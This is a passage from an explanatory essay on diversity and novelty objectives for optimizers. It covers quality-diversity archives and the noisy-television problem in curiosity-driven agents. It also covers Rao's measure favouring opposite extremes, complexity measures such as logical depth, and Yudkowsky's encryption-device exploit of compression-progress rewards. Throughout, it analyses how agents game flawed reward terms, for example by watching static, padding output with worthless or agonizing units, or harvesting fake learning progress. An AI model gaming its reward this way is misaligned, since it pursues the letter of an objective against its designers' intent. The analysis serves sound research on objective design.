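An archive preserves only the differences that its descriptors measure. If the descriptor is program length, two programs that use the same idea can land in different cells, while programs that use different ideas can compete for the same cell. The archive may then keep two versions of one idea and discard another idea entirely, even when ideas matter more than length.

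A search guided by poor descriptors can do worse than one that doesn't select for variety. In the harder mazes of *Quality Diversity*, every method guided only by the directions robots faced made less progress towards the goal than ordinary goal-seeking search, because robots could face every combination of directions without making progress through the maze. Methods guided by final positions did much better. In the hardest maze, they built better archives of directions than methods that searched for varied directions, so the variety a user wants may not be the best guide for the search. Using both sets of descriptors at once generally worked well.

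The choice of descriptors mattered less in the robot experiment, where Cully and colleagues got similar results with six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63. Almost any broad collection of gaits may include one that suits a damaged robot, whereas getting through a maze requires particular intermediate steps.

Performance can be a descriptor, so that mediocre programs compete only with other mediocre ones. Assumpção and colleagues recommend using performance and running time, and *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses performance, complexity and difference. But when Lehman and Stanley used closeness to the goal as their only descriptor, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots in opposite parts of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal.

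The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. Recording a robot's direction in ten parts of its run instead of five would increase the number of cells from 1,024 to more than a million. One alternative is to scatter a fixed number of center points through the space and assign each solution to the nearest, which keeps the archive manageable but makes each cell cover a larger region. Novelty search needs no cells, and Lehman and Stanley found that it still solved the hard maze reliably with a descriptor of 400 numbers.

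Descriptors can also come from data. In 2019 Antoine Cully proposed training a neural network to compress a robot's sensor readings into a few numbers and using those as descriptors. This saves the designer from listing them, but the numbers represent whatever varies most in the readings, which may not be what anyone cares about.

In 2023, Herbie Bradley and colleagues proposed having a language model judge both the quality of stories and poems and descriptors such as genre or tone. The model can sort texts by traits that are hard to measure with a formula, but its mistakes put texts in the wrong cells. AlphaEvolve can also have a model grade a program's simplicity, but it uses the grade as a score to improve or a reason to reject the program.

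Even good descriptors cover only some of the ways solutions differ. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best solutions in different cells probably share much of their underlying design, as successful species do. An archive of varied behaviors may therefore contain many small modifications of one design.

### Variety as a means or an end

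Most of these systems use variety as a means to another goal. Lehman and Stanley treat novelty as a stand-in for the unknown steps that lead to a goal, and they stop the search when a robot reaches it. Novikov and colleagues keep varied programs to encourage exploration. They also observe that seeking high scores on several measures often improves the score on the one that matters, perhaps because the language model sees more varied ideas. Cully and colleagues store thousands of gaits for their robot because they can't predict how it will be damaged, and one gait would be enough if they could.

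*Quality Diversity* argues that using novelty search only to find the best solution ignores the "intrinsic value of diversity itself", and it treats every region of the space as equally important. But someone could also want an archive of different good solutions for practical reasons, such as browsing designs before choosing one.

An archive also contains only designs, and storing a design takes hardly any resources. A paperclip maximizer could therefore use MAP-Elites to look for better methods and then repeat the best one forever. In the three-kinds example, an additive agent could store designs for A, B and C and still make 100 As. An agent that valued variety for its own sake would have to build designs from more than one cell, and it would need another rule to decide how many of each kind to make.

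## When an optimizer produces variety nobody wants

A designer usually tests a diversity term on a few familiar worlds. An agent that maximizes the term considers every world it can make and picks the highest-scoring one, however strange. That world may be full of random noise, split between opposite extremes, varied only in details nobody cares about, or padded with things that are worthless or harmful.

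### Random static and the noisy television

Entropy is highest where there is no pattern. A black-and-white image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has the most entropy, a million bits, when a separate coin toss decides each pixel. Almost every such image looks like the static on an untuned television. Two of these images typically differ in about 500,000 pixels, but they look the same to a viewer. An agent told to fill a gallery with high-entropy pictures would fill it with static.

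Learning agents can also end up seeking useless variety. To encourage exploration, designers often give an agent a curiosity reward for seeing things it failed to predict. This can work well, because prediction errors tend to be largest in unfamiliar places. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone, and one version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games they tried. But static stays unpredictable however much an agent learns, so the agent can keep collecting the reward forever by watching a screen of it.

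Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, where agents earned rewards for curiosity and for reaching a goal. Curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs.

### Remedies for the noisy television

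One remedy measures surprise only in features of the scene that the agent's own actions affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails when the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then affect what the television shows. Another remedy, random network distillation, has the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network. The reward fades as sights become familiar, but each new screen of static is unfamiliar. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents that carried a television through a maze still got their highest curiosity rewards from watching it.

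Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, called the problem open and proposed rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead of errors. Static offers nothing to learn, so it should earn nothing. They tested the idea on a simulated car in a valley, adding an action that replaced the car's true readings with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each method explored:

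| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predictions | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |
| Prediction error in features the agent affects | 91% | 13% |

Noise reduced exploration least for the method that rewards improvement, but without noise that method explored less than several others. Each method had only five runs, so its lead over rewarding disagreement in the noisy version could be luck.

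Two 2026 papers report further successes in small settings. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network to estimate the error that would remain after all possible learning, and subtract that estimate from the reward. In a small grid world, this worked better than rewarding prediction error or rewarding visits to rarely visited places. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent covered all of a larger grid that included a noisy region.

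Such tests don't show whether an agent fails because of its reward or because it learns poorly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, worked out what perfect maximizers would do. Their agent faces a machine whose alarm will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns off a display of random digits and colors, or keep watching the display. Perfect maximizers of prediction error keep watching. So do maximizers of empowerment (the agent's influence over what it will see) and, over long enough periods, maximizers of a bonus for rare observations. An agent rewarded for information about the world chooses to find out about the alarm. In a separate example, an agent that maximizes the entropy of the states it visits, as in Hazan's method, picks a random state and stays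 there without learning the one fact it doesn't know.

An agent that explores only to earn more later has no reason to seek out noise. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that for a gambler choosing among levers, the best exploration bonus never rises when observations get noisier. A gambler with clear observations could add noise to them and follow any strategy available to a gambler with noisy ones, so noise can't be an advantage. Agents are drawn to the television because their designers reward surprise for its own sake.

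### Crowding at opposite extremes

Rewarding distance instead of unpredictability causes a different problem, because two images can be far apart when measured pixel by pixel and still show the same scene. For example, the image farthest from a black-and-white drawing by that measure is the drawing's negative.

Suppose three kinds lie at positions 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, and an agent maximizes Rao's measure, the average distance between two random draws. Let m be the share in the middle, with the rest divided equally between the ends.

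1. The draws land on opposite ends, 1 apart, with probability (1 − m)²/2.
2. One lands in the middle and one at an end, 0.5 apart, with probability 2m(1 − m).
3. The average distance is therefore (1 − m)²/2 + m(1 − m) = (1 − m²)/2.

The measure is largest when m is zero. Putting half at each end scores 0.5, while putting a third in each position scores about 0.44. If the positions were political opinions, two opposing camps would score higher than a society with moderates.

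Choosing a set by its total distance has the same effect. The pairwise distances between ten points spaced evenly from 0 to 1 add up to about 18.3, while those between five copies of 0 and five copies of 1 add up to 25.

Real species can drop out in this way too. For one table of genetic distances between cranes, the mixture that maximizes Rao's measure leaves out some species. The ecologists Pavoine, Ollier and Pontier showed in 2005 that the best mixture keeps every kind if the distances are ultrametric, as in the three-kinds example. Ecologists can check other cases with *divcmax*, a program by Champely and Pavoine that finds the best mixture for a given table of distances.

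Averages over pairs can also hide collapse in a trained model. *ProteinZero* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write protein sequences that fold into a given shape. Wang and colleagues represented each design as an arrow of length 1 and rewarded a low average cosine between arrows. That average equals the squared length of the mean arrow, so designs split equally between north and south score as well as designs spread evenly around the compass. They note that this reward may therefore fail to penalize collapse onto a few opposed groups.

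They didn't report such a collapse. With the diversity term, two designs for the same short protein differed at 31% of positions on average, compared with 27% without it. But this check is also an average over pairs. It would still give about 31% if the designs fell into two equal groups, with identical designs within each group and differences at 62% of positions between the groups.

### Differences that cost almost nothing

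An agent will look for the difference that loses the least value among those its measure can detect. Suppose each token in the three-kinds example can have wallpaper in any of 100 colors, and repainting the wallpaper lowers the token's value by 0.01. The agent gets a bonus of 3 points for each distinct description, and a description includes both the experience and the color. It makes 100 As, each in a different color, and scores about 1,299. Even with a bonus of 3,000 points, it wouldn't make a single C, because a repainted A gets the same bonus and loses less value.

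Wang and colleagues tried rewarding their model directly for the number of positions at which its protein sequences differed. This measure counts every substitution equally, whether or not it improves the protein. Success on short proteins, judged by their predicted shape and stability, was 75%, compared with 90% when they used the arrows in a separate diversity term. Including differences between the arrows in the reward gave 79%, so the crude measure accounted for only part of the gap.

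### Paying for worthless and harmful things

Suppose the agent can also make X, a kind that is worth nothing and resembles none of the others. The agent maximizes the linear total plus λ times Weitzman's diversity. Making one X raises diversity by 1 but means giving up an A worth 10, so the agent makes an X once λ exceeds 10, the same weight at which it first makes a B. A designer who sets λ high enough to get both recordings of the symphony also gets a worthless X.

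Multiplying value by diversity can be worse. Suppose the agent maximizes average value times the Leinster–Cobbold number of order 2:

| Value of X | A | B | C | X | Linear total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X unavailable | 40 | 13 | 47 | – | 894 |
| 0 | 34 | 10 | 38 | 18 | 733 |
| −5 | 38 | 11 | 43 | 8 | 787 |

The agent devotes 18 of its 100 units to a worthless kind. Even if X is a form of agony worth −5 per unit, the agent makes 8 units of it. The formula counts the agony as bad, but the extra diversity more than makes up for the lower average.

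### Measures of complexity

Several scientists have tried to define a quantity that is low for both a blank page and static, but high for things like living organisms. Such a quantity might identify the variety worth having.

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann proposed effective complexity, the length of a concise description of a thing's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. A blank page has one simple regularity and static has almost none, so both score low. But someone must decide which features are regularities and which are random. If anything that recurs counts as a regularity, an agent can get a high score by printing a page of random letters and copying it many times. A person could rule that the letters are random, but then excluding the page depends on that person's judgment.

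Charles Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A table of future planetary positions is deep because it saves the reader a long calculation. A record of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest description is essentially the record itself, which a computer can copy out quickly. An agent that maximized depth could fill the universe with the results of long calculations that have no shortcut and no point.

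A forum post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, tries to tie depth to people by maximizing

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h),

where D(u) is the depth of the universe and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that already has a description of humanity. The objective rewards work that the description would save. However, a sealed archive containing the description could score about as well as a living civilization. The archive makes the universe deep, and a computer that already had the description could reproduce it at once. Whatever living people went on to do would add about equally to both terms.

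Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette (2014) studied why cream poured into coffee looks most interesting halfway through mixing. Entropy rises throughout, but the tendrils of cream appear and then vanish. They simulated the two liquids on a grid, averaged the picture over small squares and measured the compressed size of the result. This "apparent complexity" rose and then fell when the particles interacted, but never became large when they moved independently.

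Apparent complexity describes coffee well but is a poor objective to maximize. Suppose the picture has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the averaging squares are 10 by 10. Fine static averages out to an even gray, which compresses to almost nothing. An agent can instead color each whole square black or white at random. Averaging leaves these 10,000 squares unchanged, and their random pattern can't be compressed, so this coarser static scores far higher than cream swirling through coffee.

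In *complexity based moral values*, another forum discussion, one writer argues that the whole approach rests on a mistake. The writer says people want others to be happy for specific reasons, such as enjoying a work of art, and those reasons happen to be complex. People don't want happiness to depend on just any complicated fact, such as one about the cars someone passed on the way to work.

### Learning progress and mid-level novelty

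Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) defines data as interesting to an observer while the observer is learning to compress it better. A blank wall stops being interesting once the observer has learned it, and static never becomes interesting. Hou and colleagues' remedy for the noisy television belongs to the same tradition. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) treats interest as a guide to which data will allow further progress.

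The full design in Schmidhuber (2010) includes a separate component that learns which actions bring more of this reward, and a strong enough version could exploit the reward. After Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky objected that an agent could build a device that picks a secret key, encrypts a long, regular pattern of ones and zeros, and then reveals the key. A million encrypted bits look random until the key arrives and the agent can compress them to a few hundred. This counts as enormous progress, and the device can start again with a new key. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Rayhawk with a similar objection, that the definition counts some things as interesting that people don't find interesting.

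Rewards for learning can also favor learning slowly over learning everything. In an example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One reward adds up how much the probability of each of the 16 possibilities changes. Learning all four bits at once earns 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875, because the true possibility gains 15/16 and the others lose the same total. Learning a single bit earns 1, because half the remaining possibilities lose a total probability of 0.5 and the other half gain it, so learning three bits one at a time earns 3. Rewarding the number of bits learned avoids this, since four bits earn 4 and three earn 3. But Yudkowsky's device supplies real information with every new key, so an agent rewarded for bits could still be satisfied with it.

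Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* proposes a steady supply of novelty at a middle level, between low-level processes such as breathing and high-level ones such as thinking. An activity at that level is novel if it offers something to learn that earlier insights don't cover. To illustrate the danger of choosing the wrong level, Yudkowsky describes a conscious chess machine that enjoys every new game until it sees that its own program runs the same steps each time.

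By this standard, a person would find the encryption device boring after a few keys. An agent needs a rule to reach the same conclusion, and the essay doesn't give one. An agent that counts each key as a new insight would still accept the device. If it counts all decryption as one activity, it might invent board games with random rules instead. Many of those games would be dull, but some would give people something new to learn, so this shortcut comes closer to what people want. Avoiding unwanted variety still depends on judging which activities count as the same.

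### Thresholds, graded similarity and limits on the diversity term

A quality threshold stops bad members from counting towards diversity. If only kinds worth at least 5 per unit count, the agent has no reason to make X when it is worth 0 or −5. But if X is worth exactly 5, the agent gives it 27 of the 100 units. A threshold of 8.5 would exclude that X, but also C, the only original kind unlike A. Thresholds also don't prevent wallpaper, since a repainted A is still worth almost 10.

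Graded similarity removes most of the reward for wallpaper, because a repainted A is nearly identical to the original. Whether it prevents crowding at the extremes depends on how we turn distances into similarities. For the three positions on a line, setting similarity to one minus distance still leaves the middle empty, and by Leinster and Meckes' theorem, changing the order q doesn't help. With the formula e^(−ud), where d is distance, the middle gets about 16% when u is 1 and 31% when u is 5. The formula works because moving further apart makes little difference beyond a certain distance. Capping distances at 0.5 has a similar effect and gives each position a third. Graded similarity still won't exclude X, because X really is unlike everything else.

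Limiting the size of the diversity term protects against errors that nobody anticipated. Suppose the agent adds a diversity term to the linear total, and the term always lies between 0 and 50. A world of 100 As scores at least 1,000, so however badly the designer chose the diversity measure, the agent will choose another world only if that world's linear total is at least 950.

The same limit restricts good variety. The agent gives up 2 points for each C it makes, so it will never make more than 25, even with a million units of resource. A limit of 5% of the best possible total would allow more variety in larger worlds, but also more damage. With a million units, the diversity term could be worth up to 500,000 points, and a bad enough measure could lead the agent to make up to 33,000 units of agony worth −5 each.
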